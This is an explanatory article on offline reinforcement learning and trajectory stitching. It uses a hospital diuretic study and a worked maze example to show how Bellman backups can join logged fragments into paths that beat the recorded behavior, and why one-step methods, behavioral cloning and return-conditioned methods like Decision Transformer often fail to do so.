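# Trajectory stitching: how offline reinforcement learning outperforms the behavior it was trained on

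## What does it mean to learn from a fixed log of behavior?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their consequences, usually called the log or the dataset. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error, but an offline one cannot try anything out while it learns. Some offline methods still produce behavior that scores higher than the behavior in the log, partly through trajectory stitching, which joins pieces of different recorded episodes into a course of action that nobody followed from start to finish. If a program takes only actions that someone has taken before, how much does that limit what it can achieve?

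### The vocabulary, in one hospital

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied the records of 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019. The patients were adults who came in through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen. Each day their doctors decided whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that helps clear fluid from the lungs by making the kidneys shed water. Doctors vary a good deal in when they start and stop the drug, and the researchers wanted to know which rule for giving it would result in the most patients going home alive.

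A *state* is a description of the situation at the moment of a decision. Lee and colleagues grouped similar patient-days into 60 states, using 243 features of each patient-day, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier drugs. An *action* is what the decision-maker does, here giving the drug or withholding it. A *reward* is a number that scores the result: plus 100 if the patient left the hospital alive, minus 100 if the patient died, and zero on the days in between. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, here one hospital stay, or its first eight days if it lasted longer.

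The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The quality of a policy is the return it earns on average:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $H$ the last step, and $p_\pi$ the distribution of trajectories when $\pi$ makes the decisions. With the hospital's $\gamma$ of 0.99, a discharge rewarded at step 4 contributes $100 \times 0.99^4$, or about 96.1, and one at step 8 about 92.3. The researchers held back 6,805 stays from 2019 for testing and estimated that, under the doctors' own decisions, these had a death rate of 6.22 percent and an average undiscounted return of 87.56, which is 93.78 minus 6.22.

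*Value* is the return to expect from a given point onward. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, assumes that the policy $\pi$ makes every decision from there. The value of an action in a state, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, assumes that the decision-maker takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The state's value is the average over the actions:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In one of the 60 states, doctors gave the drug on 454 of 1,326 patient-days, or 34 percent. The value of that state under the doctors' policy is therefore 0.34 times the value of giving the drug plus 0.66 times the value of withholding it. If giving it has the higher value, a policy that always gives the drug in this state, and otherwise does what the doctors did, gets a higher return than they did. The policy that Lee and colleagues' method learned always gives the drug in this state.

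All of this assumes that the state contains all the relevant information. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, define the Markov assumption as the claim that a patient's future depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the patient got there. They discuss a study of septic shock, a life-threatening collapse of blood pressure during infection, that described each patient by 14 current variables. They object that such a description leaves out recent trends and earlier treatment, so two patients who need different care can have identical descriptions. This matters for trajectory stitching because joining the first half of one patient's stay to the second half of another's makes sense only if the two patients were in the same condition at the join.

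### Whose behavior is in the log?

The *behavior policy*, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever policy produced the log. It is called a single policy for convenience, but a log is a mixture because it records ordinary work, which many people share. Doctors on different shifts and in different years made the Michigan decisions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) drew on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert demonstrations, random behavior, logs from production controllers and human decisions of mixed quality among the usual contents of such datasets.

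Lee and colleagues estimated the behavior policy by counting how often doctors gave the drug in each state. This estimate is sensible, but it may describe a policy that no one followed. Suppose one doctor gives the drug on both days of a two-day stay and another withholds it on both days. They see equal numbers of similar patients, and the patients' recorded states do not reveal who is treating them. Counting yields a probability of one half on each day. A program that acted on those probabilities would give half its patients the drug on only one day, which neither doctor ever did. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the behavior policy as unknown to the learner and let it depend on the whole history of an episode.

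### Copying the log and improving on it

The simplest thing to do with a log is to copy it. *Behavioral cloning* is supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a program to label photographs, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the label. For a log of $N$ state-action pairs, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

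$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The quantity is a log-likelihood ("log" here means logarithm). For the state in which doctors gave the drug 34 percent of the time, the objective is $0.34\log p + 0.66\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the cloned policy gives the drug. It is largest at $p = 0.34$, so perfect cloning reproduces the doctors' split. The formula doesn't include rewards, so the patients who died count as much as those who went home. When actions are continuous, such as the force in a robot's joint, practitioners often minimize the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one instead.

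Cloning is a good choice when the log comes from experts, and it is a useful baseline even when it does not. Bista recommends running it first in any offline study. If a more complex method cannot beat it, he warns, the log may hold too little information for improvement, or the method may be fitting errors in its own value estimates.

*Offline reinforcement learning* keeps the rewards. Its log consists of transitions, each with a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that came next, and its aim is the policy with the highest return:

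$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{using only} \quad \mathcal{D}=\{(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Offline reinforcement learning pursues the same objective $J$ as ordinary reinforcement learning, but the learner's evidence is limited to a fixed log. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the difficulty in terms of "what if" questions in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard tutorial. To outperform the logged behavior, a policy has to act differently, so the learner must judge courses of action whose outcomes it never observed. If an action is missing from the log, its value estimate can be badly wrong (extrapolation error), and most offline algorithms include some safeguard against this. Lee and colleagues barred their policy from actions that doctors were unlikely to choose in the same state.

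Their policy left the decision to the doctors in 36 of the 60 states, because neither choice made much difference to the outcome. It recommended the majority's action in 22 states and went against the majority in two. The researchers estimated that it would have cut deaths in the 2019 stays from 6.2 to 5.7 percent, though the confidence interval for the reduction reaches down to zero. They estimated a larger drop, from 3.8 to 2.2 percent, for the 2,152 stays that passed through the two states where the policy went against the majority.

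No patient has received treatment under this policy, and the figures are estimates from the same kind of record that trained it. The estimation method gives extra weight to past stays in which doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Those stays are a minority, so the 2,152 carry about as much information as 550 would in a direct comparison. Reweighting also cannot recover a reason for treatment that nobody wrote down. Murray and colleagues make this point about the septic-shock study, whose model projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if doctors had followed its timing for the drug vasopressin. Pooled randomized trials of drugs in this class give a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since the trials compared patients with and without the drug and the model chose when to start it. Murray and colleagues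 still call the projected benefit larger than expected, and they are right to want a prospective test.

### Why work offline at all?

Given these handicaps, learning by trial and error would be preferable, but often it is not possible. Levine and colleagues rule out letting a half-trained policy treat patients, and they note that doctors would hesitate over a fully trained one. The same objection applies to a policy driving a car in traffic. In robotics the obstacle is more often the time and labor required. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, report that their experiments, with 6,500 trajectories, took 800 hours of robot time and 270 hours of human labor. A method that needed that much new data after each adjustment would be very slow to develop.

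Logs of behavior often exist already. Hospitals keep treatment records, and companies store conversations between staff and customers. A log collected for one task may also serve another. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and suggest that it could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from that experience alone.

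### What counts as being "in the data"?

In the soup example, every step appears in the data but the complete recipe does not, so "in the data" can mean more than one thing. The technical term is *support*, the set of things to which the data gives non-zero probability. It means little unless we specify which things, such as single steps or whole recipes.

- **Support of states:** the situations that the behavior policy reaches with non-zero probability.
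- **Support of actions in a state:** the actions that the behavior policy takes in that state with non-zero probability. Ni and colleagues use a practical version, which counts an action only if its frequency in the log exceeds a small threshold, and which leaves the set empty for a state that the log does not contain.
- **Support of whole trajectories:** the complete sequences of states and actions that the behavior policy produces with non-zero probability. For a mixture of several people or programs, a trajectory belongs to this set if at least one of them could have produced it alone.

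In the earlier example of the two doctors, giving the drug on the first day is within the support of actions, and so is withholding it on the second. But a course of treatment that does both is outside the support of trajectories, because neither doctor would ever follow it.

The gap widens quickly with the length of the task. Sixty states over eight days allow $60^8$ sequences of states, about 168 trillion, not counting drug decisions. Most of them are medically implausible, but even a tiny plausible fraction would far outnumber the 36,570 recorded stays. Yet a typical state in the Michigan training data appears in more than 3,700 patient-days, which is plenty for comparing two actions.

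A policy restricted to the actions recorded in each state may still combine them into trajectories that are not in the log. Whether this restriction keeps the policy safe therefore depends on whether harm comes from single actions or from their combined effect.

The same gap makes it possible to outperform the log. In a task with a single decision, a policy that takes only recorded actions can at best match the best of them. The hospital case cannot show whether the best recorded trajectory is also the limit in longer tasks. It compares the learned policy with the doctors' average, and no policy could beat the best recorded stays, since patients survived in 94.6 percent of the recorded stays and survival earned the top reward.

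Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, describe a maze and a log of journeys through it. No trajectory in the log goes from the start, A, to the goal, D, but some of them cross at a point E. If only a trajectory from A to D earns a reward, every trajectory in the log has a return of zero. A policy that makes only recorded moves can still follow one path from A to E and another from E to D, and so earn a return that no trajectory in the log achieved.

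## How can joined fragments beat every recorded trajectory?

The maze that Kumar and colleagues describe, with a few rewards and one extra exit added, is small enough to solve by hand. The solution shows where the extra return comes from and why some offline methods miss it.

### The hundred-trajectory example

A traveler starts at A or at C. From A, one move leads to F, pays 4 and ends the journey. The other leads to E and pays 2. The only move from C is to E, and it pays nothing. At E the traveler chooses between B, which pays 1, and D, which pays 5, and the journey ends at either. Moves always succeed and there is no discount, so the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The log contains 100 journeys:

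| Trajectory | Times in the log | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A → E → B | 45 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| A → F | 45 | 4 |
| C → E → D | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The average return in the log is 3.65 and the best is 5. The path A → E → D would return 2 + 5 = 7. Nobody in the log took it, though 45 travelers went from A to E and 10 went from E to D. Cloning the log would still send a traveler from A along this path only about one time in eleven.

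### The Bellman backup

A person could read the best route off a map. A program that has only a list of transitions can find it by updating the value of each action from the value of the state that the action leads to. This update is called a Bellman backup, after Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use a version suited to a fixed log. Written as an update, it is

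$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a':\,\pi_\beta(a'\mid s')>0}Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The maximum covers only the actions that the behavior policy takes in $s'$. If an action can lead to several states, the learner averages over them. Updating one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping.

Suppose every value starts at zero. After one pass over the log, each move is worth its own reward: 4 for A to F, 2 for A to E, 1 for E to B and 5 for E to D, so F still looks like the better choice at A. On the second pass, the best move out of E is worth 5, so the value of going from A to E rises to 2 + 5 = 7. A third pass changes nothing. A policy that takes the highest-valued move in each state now goes from A to E to D and earns 7, which is 2 more than the best journey in the log earned.

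In that sum, the 2 comes from journeys that started at A and ended poorly at B, and the 5 comes from journeys that started at C. The backup handles one transition at a time, so it doesn't matter which journey a transition came from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that dynamic programming can pass the value of a good state back to an earlier move even when the full trajectory containing that move was not optimal.

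### Why one round of improvement falls short

Some offline methods are more cautious. They first estimate the values of the behavior policy itself and then choose the best action according to those estimates. In the first stage they replace the maximum with an average over what the behavior policy does next:

$$Q^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_\beta(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi_\beta}(s',a')$$

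Of the 55 travelers who reached E, 45 went on to B and 10 to D. Under the behavior policy, E is therefore worth $(45\times1+10\times5)/55 = 95/55$, or about 1.73. Going from A to E is worth 2 + 1.73 = 3.73, which is less than the 4 available at F, so the learner picks F.

The learner has also found that D is the better move at E, but the new policy never reaches E from A, because the learner compared the moves at A as though it would follow the logged behavior afterwards. A second round corrects this error by estimating the values of the new policy, which always goes from E to D.

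| Policy being evaluated | Value of E | Value of A → E | Value of A → F | Best move at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy (round 1) | 1.73 | 3.73 | 4 | F |
| Policy from round 1 (round 2) | 5 | 7 | 4 | E |

If travelers start at A and C in the same proportions as in the log, the average return rises from 3.65 to 4.1 after one round of improvement and to 6.8 after two. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that a single round in their maze can join segments but often joins the wrong ones.

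Running the first round for longer does not help. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a step of policy improvement from the many iterations a program may need within that step before its estimates settle. In the example, the estimates settle at 1.73, the correct value of E for a traveler who follows the behavior in the log.

More data of the same kind does not help either, because a log of 100,000 journeys in the same proportions also gives 1.73. Going from A to E beats going to F only if more than a quarter of the travelers at E go to D. With 45 journeys ending at B, a single round would need at least 16 journeys to D, and the log has 10.

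Kostrikov and colleagues built a similar case in a U-shaped maze with one start and one goal. Entering the goal gave a reward of 10, and every other move gave 0. One move in four sent the program to a random location instead of the one it chose. The dataset held one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random moves. The estimated values of the behavior policy shrank toward zero too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. Most random moves make no progress toward the goal, so averaging over them gives even a good location a value near zero if it is far from the reward. The researchers' method, which approximates the backup with a maximum, produced values close to the true optimum.

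### What further rounds can cost

More rounds do not always give a better policy. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener et al. (2021) treat the two approaches as one procedure that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy $K$ times. Their one-step method, with $K=1$, beat the published scores of more elaborate repeated methods on most of the simulated robot-control tasks they tried. They attribute the repeated methods' lower scores to errors in the estimated values.

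In the maze, suppose that going from E to D really gives an average reward of 1.5, and the ten recorded travelers averaged 5 by luck. The one-round learner gives this error a weight of only 10/55, so it overestimates E by about 0.64 and still correctly chooses F. The backup with a maximum passes on the whole error of 3.5, so it sends travelers from A to E, where they get 3.5 on average instead of the 4 they could have had at F.

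Each extra round favors the actions with the highest estimates, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong. The learner can't test them because it has only a fixed log.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one round of policy improvement with several on a grid where one state reliably gave a reward of 1 and many bad states gave noisy rewards averaging −0.5. With 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, one round often did better. They then changed the behavior policy so that it covered the noisy states better and was worse at spreading the value of the good state, and several rounds did much better than one.

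This fits the result from the U-shaped maze, where the rewards had no noise and the behavior was almost entirely random. Repeated improvement helps when the logged data is good enough to estimate values accurately and the behavior in it is far from the best. Brandfonbrener and colleagues admit that they have no precise theory of when it starts to help.

### Three abilities under one name

The name "stitching" comes from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a widely used collection of datasets and simulated tasks for testing offline methods. They use it to mean joining a trajectory from A to B with one from B to C, and contrast this with relying on generalization outside the dataset.

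Maze2D and AntMaze are two groups of maze tasks built to test for stitching. In Maze2D the program steers a ball, and in AntMaze it controls a four-legged robot that earns a reward only at the goal. The data come from sending the ball or robot between goals that were often unrelated to the test.

Researchers soon used "stitching" to mean more than joining two journeys end to end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as producing a policy better than any single demonstrated trajectory. In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) found that the term covers three distinct abilities, and an algorithm can have some of them without the others.

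One ability is finding a good path that is rare in the log, which is mainly a matter of using data efficiently. A method that bootstraps can assemble more examples of a rare path from pieces of other trajectories, whether it averages over the recorded next actions, as the SARSA algorithm does, or takes the maximum, as Q-learning does.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, give an example of the gain. A shop tests 100 versions of a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page, to find out which sells most. Suppose it shows each version to 1,000 visitors, 2 percent of them click through to the checkout, and 5 percent of those buy. Each version then has about one sale, far too few to compare versions directly. The shop can instead estimate the chance of a sale at the checkout from all 2,000 visits to it, then multiply this by each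 version's click rate. With these figures, the typical error in a version's estimated sales rate falls from about 100 percent of the rate to about 25 percent.

Cheikhi and Russo proved a general formula for this gain. It compares bootstrapping with Monte Carlo learning, which uses only the returns observed after each visit to a state. As the number of trajectories grows, the ratio of their mean squared errors (MSE) approaches

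$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{bootstrap}}(s)}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{Monte Carlo}}(s)}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu_s}\big[C(s,s')\big]$$

Here $C(s,s')$ is the share of visits to a later state $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. The weights $\mu_s$ favor later states that trajectories from $s$ reach often and whose outcomes vary a lot. In the shop example, each version of the page accounts for only one in a hundred checkout visits, and the ratio is about 0.06. If trajectories from different starting points never meet before they end, the ratio is 1 and bootstrapping gives no improvement. The theorem concerns estimating the value of fixed behavior, so it does not cover the gain from choosing better actions.

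Another ability is to evaluate policies that did not collect the data and improve them over several rounds. In the maze, this raises the return starting at A from 4 to 7. Of the two algorithms, only Q-learning has this ability.

Stitching can also mean linking states that never occur together in one trajectory, which is the sense closest to the original definition in *D4RL*. Both SARSA and Q-learning can do this. In the maze, every recorded traveler who went from A to E earned 3, yet the one-round learner valued that move at 3.73. The extra 0.73 came from travelers who started at C. The learner had linked A to D, but without a second round it gave the link too little weight to choose it.

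Ghugare and colleagues stress that this last ability does more than make up for small datasets. Suppose one person made all the journeys from A and always went from E to B, while another made all the journeys from C and always went from E to D. A million more journeys would still not include A → E → D. If everyone at E had instead gone to D with probability 10/55, the chance that all 45 journeys from A ended at B would be about 1 in 8,000, so the log looks much more like a record of two people with different habits.

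Their analysis also casts doubt on the standard test, the maze datasets in *D4RL*. They found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occur together in a training trajectory, so a program can do well without stitching.

### How many paths one shared state opens

If $k$ fragments lead into a state and $m$ lead out of it, there are $k\times m$ ways to pass through it. In the maze, two moves lead into E and two lead out, which gives four paths. The log has two of them, A → E → B and C → E → D. The other two are A → E → D, which returns 7, and C → E → B, which returns 1, less than any journey in the log. Joining fragments therefore gives both better and worse paths, and the learner depends on its value estimates to tell them apart.

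The number of possible paths grows quickly when trajectories share several states in a row. Suppose ten trajectories start at the same place and pass through the same three states in the same order. Each has four legs, and each leg of a new path can come from any of the ten, so there are $10^4$, or 10,000, possible paths. A program can find the best one by working backward from the end and comparing ten options at each of the four places where a leg begins, 40 in all, without listing every path. Ghugare and colleagues describe dynamic programming as considering every way of joining the trajectories and selecting the best.

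The joined fragments can be as short as a single action. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a heating and cooling system that should minimize a building's carbon footprint, with data from several imperfect controllers in different buildings. A better policy might take an unusually good action from one controller in one state and from another controller in the next, switching source at almost every decision.

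A program can also lose these joins by updating its values over too many steps at once. In an $n$-step backup, the learner adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimated value:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\;\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}+\gamma^{n}\,V(s_{t+n})$$

With $n=2$, the update follows each traveler to B, so the value of going from A to E is the recorded 2 + 1 = 3. This value leaves out the option of switching to D at E, and the learner chooses F.

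*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) shows the same failure on a four-by-four grid. The log has two mediocre routes, the best route combines short stretches of both, and three-step backups miss it. Researchers use longer backups anyway because each bootstrapped update copies some error from the next estimate, and these errors build up over a long task. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the program choose how far ahead to look in each state.

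Extra paths can improve the learned policy in job-shop scheduling, the problem of assigning the steps of many jobs to a limited number of machines. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained an offline method on schedules made by simple rules, by genetic algorithms and by random choice. Its policies matched or outperformed the methods that produced the schedules. Training on random schedules gave better policies than training on schedules from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms, because random choices cover more combinations of state and action.

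The researchers attribute this to two features of scheduling. Every decision earns a reward that measures exactly how much it lengthens the schedule, and every schedule takes the same number of decisions, however bad it is. Robot control and video games usually lack these features. Random data is normally the worst kind to learn from in those settings because random behavior tends to fail early, and an extra way out of a state adds little if it leads only to an early failure.

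### When no two trajectories cross

The journeys in the maze meet because they all pass through the same E, but in larger problems trajectories rarely share an exact state. In AntMaze, the state describes the robot's position and the movement of its legs in continuous numbers, so two trajectories almost never match exactly. If a program treated every recorded state as unique, it would have only one action and one next state for each. Taking the maximum over actions would then change nothing, so the estimated values would equal the recorded returns and no fragments would join.

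Joining fragments therefore depends on the learner treating similar states alike. The Michigan researchers did this explicitly by sorting patient-days into 60 states. A neural network does it implicitly, because adjusting its estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for similar ones.

Ghugare and colleagues cluster the recorded states by distance. If a training example leads toward one state in a cluster, they can extend it with the later part of another trajectory that passes through the same cluster. They note that a good distance measure is hard to find for states with many dimensions, such as images.

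Distance can be misleading in simple mazes as well. Two points on either side of a wall are close on the map, but a robot may need a hundred steps to get from one to the other. *ASTRO* (2025), which creates additional training trajectories, instead measures distance in time and chooses targets that the program can reach. It then generates the missing actions between two fragments and corrects them when a simulated run drifts off course.

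Deciding which situations the learner should treat as alike is difficult, as Cheikhi and Russo show with their web shop. If the program records which version of the page each visitor saw before the checkout, every version has its own checkout state, so no data is pooled and bootstrapping does no better than Monte Carlo learning. If the program discards that information, its estimates become much more precise, but they are biased if the version a visitor saw affects the chance of a sale at the checkout.

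The same choice decides the outcome in the maze. If the learner treats "E, reached from A" and "E, reached from C" as separate states, going from A to E is worth 3 and it chooses F. If it treats them as one state, it expects 7 from A → E → D. But suppose there is a locked door on the way to D, and travelers pick up the key at C. A traveler from A would then have to go to B instead, for a return of 3, which is less than the 4 available at F. The log doesn't contain enough information to rule this out, because none of the 45 travelers who went from A to E tried to reach D.

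## Why does behavioral cloning rarely join fragments?

Behavioral cloning copies actions state by state, so a clone can switch from one recorded trajectory to another wherever they meet. In the hundred-trajectory example it does this often. At A the log has 45 moves to E and 45 to F, so the clone picks each half the time. At E it goes to B with probability 45/55 and to D with probability 10/55. Its average return from A is

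$$\tfrac12\times 4+\tfrac12\left(2+\tfrac{45}{55}\times 1+\tfrac{10}{55}\times 5\right)\approx 3.86$$

The clone seems to have improved on the recorded travelers who started at A, who averaged only 3.5. But it sends most travelers from C on to B, and they average 1.73 instead of 5. Over all starts, the clone earns 3.65, the same as the log's average.

| Trajectory | Return | Per 100 journeys in the log | Per 100 journeys of the clone |
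|---|---|---|---|
| A → F | 4 | 45 | 45 |
| A → E → B | 3 | 45 | 36.8 |
| A → E → D | 7 | 0 | 8.2 |
| C → E → D | 5 | 10 | 1.8 |
| C → E → B | 1 | 0 | 8.2 |

The clone takes the best path, A → E → D, on one in eleven of its journeys from A, and only by chance. Training makes that path no more likely than the separate frequencies of its two moves imply. When the clone swaps the endings of two journeys at E, one traveler gains 4 and the other loses 4.

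### Why the averages match

The cancellation is an instance of a general result. Suppose several policies $\beta_h$ produced the log, where $h$ stands for whoever was acting. A perfect clone averages them, giving each policy a weight equal to its share of the visits to the state:

$$\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_h \beta_h(a\mid s)\,p(h\mid s)$$

Let $d(s)$ be the share of time spent in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Every arrival in a state is either a start or the result of a move from some earlier state, so

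$$d(s')=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $p_0$ gives the frequencies of starting states and $p$ the chance that a move leads to $s'$. The log's frequencies satisfy this equation, because $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the proportion in which the log shows each action. The clone's frequencies satisfy it too, because $\beta$ is the clone's policy. For $\gamma$ below one the equation has only one solution, so the clone visits each state as often as the mixture did. It also takes each action there equally often, and therefore earns the same average reward.

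Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove a broader version in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. It covers policies that act on memory of earlier steps and policies that change while they collect data.

The result applies to a perfect clone. A real clone makes errors, and some of them lead to states that the log barely covers. A clone also becomes less likely to find the best path with each join. If ten trajectories pass through the same three states, as in the earlier example, a clone follows the best of the 10,000 possible paths about once in 10,000 attempts.

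### Copying only the good trajectories

Copying only the trajectories that went well still doesn't join the fragments. Keeping those with a return of 4 or more leaves 45 journeys from A to F and 10 from C through E to D. The clone now always goes to D from E, but it never goes to E from A, so its return from A is 4. Raising the threshold to 5 removes every journey from A, and lowering it to 3 keeps the whole log.

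The filter keeps or discards each trajectory as a whole. The move from A to E appears only in trajectories that ended badly, so the filter discards it with them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Decision Transformer*, calling it percentile behavior cloning. They sorted episodes by return and cloned the best 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data. With plenty of data, the best of these variants matched or beat more elaborate offline methods. They note, however, that finding the right percentage requires trying out the resulting policies, which offline learning rules out.

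Filtering also throws away information about how to act. Chen and colleagues used only 1 percent of a large dataset of Atari games. On Breakout, cloning the best tenth of that data scored 28.5, while cloning all of it scored 138.9.

### Asking for a higher return

Return-conditioned cloning keeps every trajectory and gives the policy an extra input, the return that the trajectory went on to earn. After training, the user requests a high return and the policy imitates whatever the log shows for that result. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that this method learns from unlimited data as

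$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

where $g$ is the requested return. Each action keeps its frequency in the log, reweighted by how often it led to $g$.

At A, the log pairs a return of 3 with E and a return of 4 with F. It has no example there with a return of 7, so estimating the choice for 7 from counts gives zero divided by zero. A neural network will still produce an answer, probably F, because F went with the higher return in its training data.

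The second half of the path would be easy. The program subtracts each reward from the request after every step, so a traveler sent to E with a request for 7 would arrive with 5 still to earn. In the log, earning 5 from E goes with moving to D, so the program would choose D. The method fails only at A, where choosing E requires knowing that E can lead to more than any traveler from A ever earned.

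Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning finds the best policy in a deterministic environment if the log contains the best achievable return from every starting state and the user requests exactly that return. The maze is deterministic, but no journey in the log earned 7, the best achievable return from A.

Their stitching counterexample has the same structure as the maze. Two groups of trajectories start at different states and pass through a shared state, where one group always takes a bad action and the other always takes a good one. They show that return conditioning can fail to find the best policy in this case, even with unlimited data.

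A clone conditioned on return can still choose badly when the log contains a high return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an environment with two branches. On the better branch, one move gives a reward of 1 at each step, but the behavior policy takes it only one time in ten. On the worse branch, one move gives a reward of 0.5, and the behavior policy takes it half the time. A return of 3 requires three rare moves on the better branch, a chance of 1 in 1,000, or six common moves on the worse branch, a chance of 1 in 64. A clone asked for a return of 3 therefore mostly picks the worse branch.

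Conditioning on a return identifies the better branch only if the return is too high for the worse branch to reach. In a task of $H$ steps, observing such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or ten billion for 20 steps. A Bellman backup avoids this problem because the data must contain each move but not a whole trajectory of good moves.

Random rewards make things worse. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. If the requested return is 1, the policy always chooses the second action, because only that action ever gave 1, and it averages 0.01. Lowering the request to 0.99 fixes this case, but the researchers give another in which no request works.

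They also tested return conditioning with neural networks. A simulated point moved around a plane, and the training data came from random walks that drifted toward one corner. The point earned 1 in a central goal region and lost 1 in a larger ring around it. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring, so few if any of them had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn one. The policies did well when the reward rose smoothly toward the goal, though worse than Implicit Q-Learning, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced.

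### Did Decision Transformer stitch?

Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer is the best-known return-conditioned method. It represents a trajectory as a sequence containing the return still to come, the state and the action at each step. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, predicts the next action from this sequence.

In an early demonstration, the researchers trained Decision Transformer on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step until the walk reached a goal. It then produced shortest paths, which they described as policy improvement "without the need for dynamic programming." Ghugare and colleagues count the paper among those that claim a supervised method can stitch.

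The demonstration doesn't show that the learner joins fragments. A random walk has some chance of following the shortest path from any node, so a large enough log may already contain complete optimal trajectories. A learner could succeed by finding these rare paths, without linking states that never occur in the same trajectory.

The method can also succeed by generating the highest plausible return afresh at each state, as the model did in the graph task. In the maze, such a model would generate 4 at A and go to F. But if B gave a reward of 3 instead of 1, the recorded journey A → E → B would return 5, so the model would go to E. If it looked only at its current state, it would then choose D for a reward of 5, bringing its total return to 7. This approach can therefore join fragments when the recorded journey already makes the right first move look best.

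Even that gain depends on A being absent from the model's input. Decision Transformer reads up to several dozen past steps, and in the log every traveler who reached E from A went on to B. If A is still in the input, the model has no example of such a traveler going to D.

Chen and colleagues found that a long history greatly improved scores on Atari. On Breakout, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 when the model was given only the current step. They suggest that the history may help the model identify which policy produced the actions. Identifying the policy helps the model copy it, but works against joining its moves to another policy's.

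*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) describes limited stitching ability as a significant weakness of the original Decision Transformer and addresses it by adjusting the history length at test time. In the maze, a short enough history would leave out A, so E would again be one state with two exits.

Other results fit the view that the original Decision Transformer mainly finds good trajectories within the log. In one test, the program earned a reward at a door only if it had picked up a key two rooms earlier. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, of which about 3 percent succeeded, Decision Transformer solved the task 94.6 percent of the time. Cloning only the successful trajectories worked about as well, at 95.1 percent. Conservative Q-Learning, a method based on learned values, solved it 13.3 percent of the time because it couldn't carry the reward back over such a long delay.

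On the Atari game Seaquest, the model sometimes exceeded the best return in its dataset when the researchers requested a higher one. That would count as stitching under looser definitions of the word. But its average score was about 2.5 percent of a professional player's, so the data left much room for improvement.

### Asking for a destination

The user can request a state to reach instead of a return. *RvS* (2021) groups methods for both kinds of request into one family, which trains a policy on the outcome that followed each recorded action. Goal-conditioned training takes a recorded state and action and uses a later state from the same trajectory as the goal.

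This removes the difficulty with rewards, but the same gap remains in the maze. The log contains examples of reaching E, B and F from A, but D occurs only after C. There is therefore no example of going from A to D to imitate, although the log shows how to get from A to E and from E to D.

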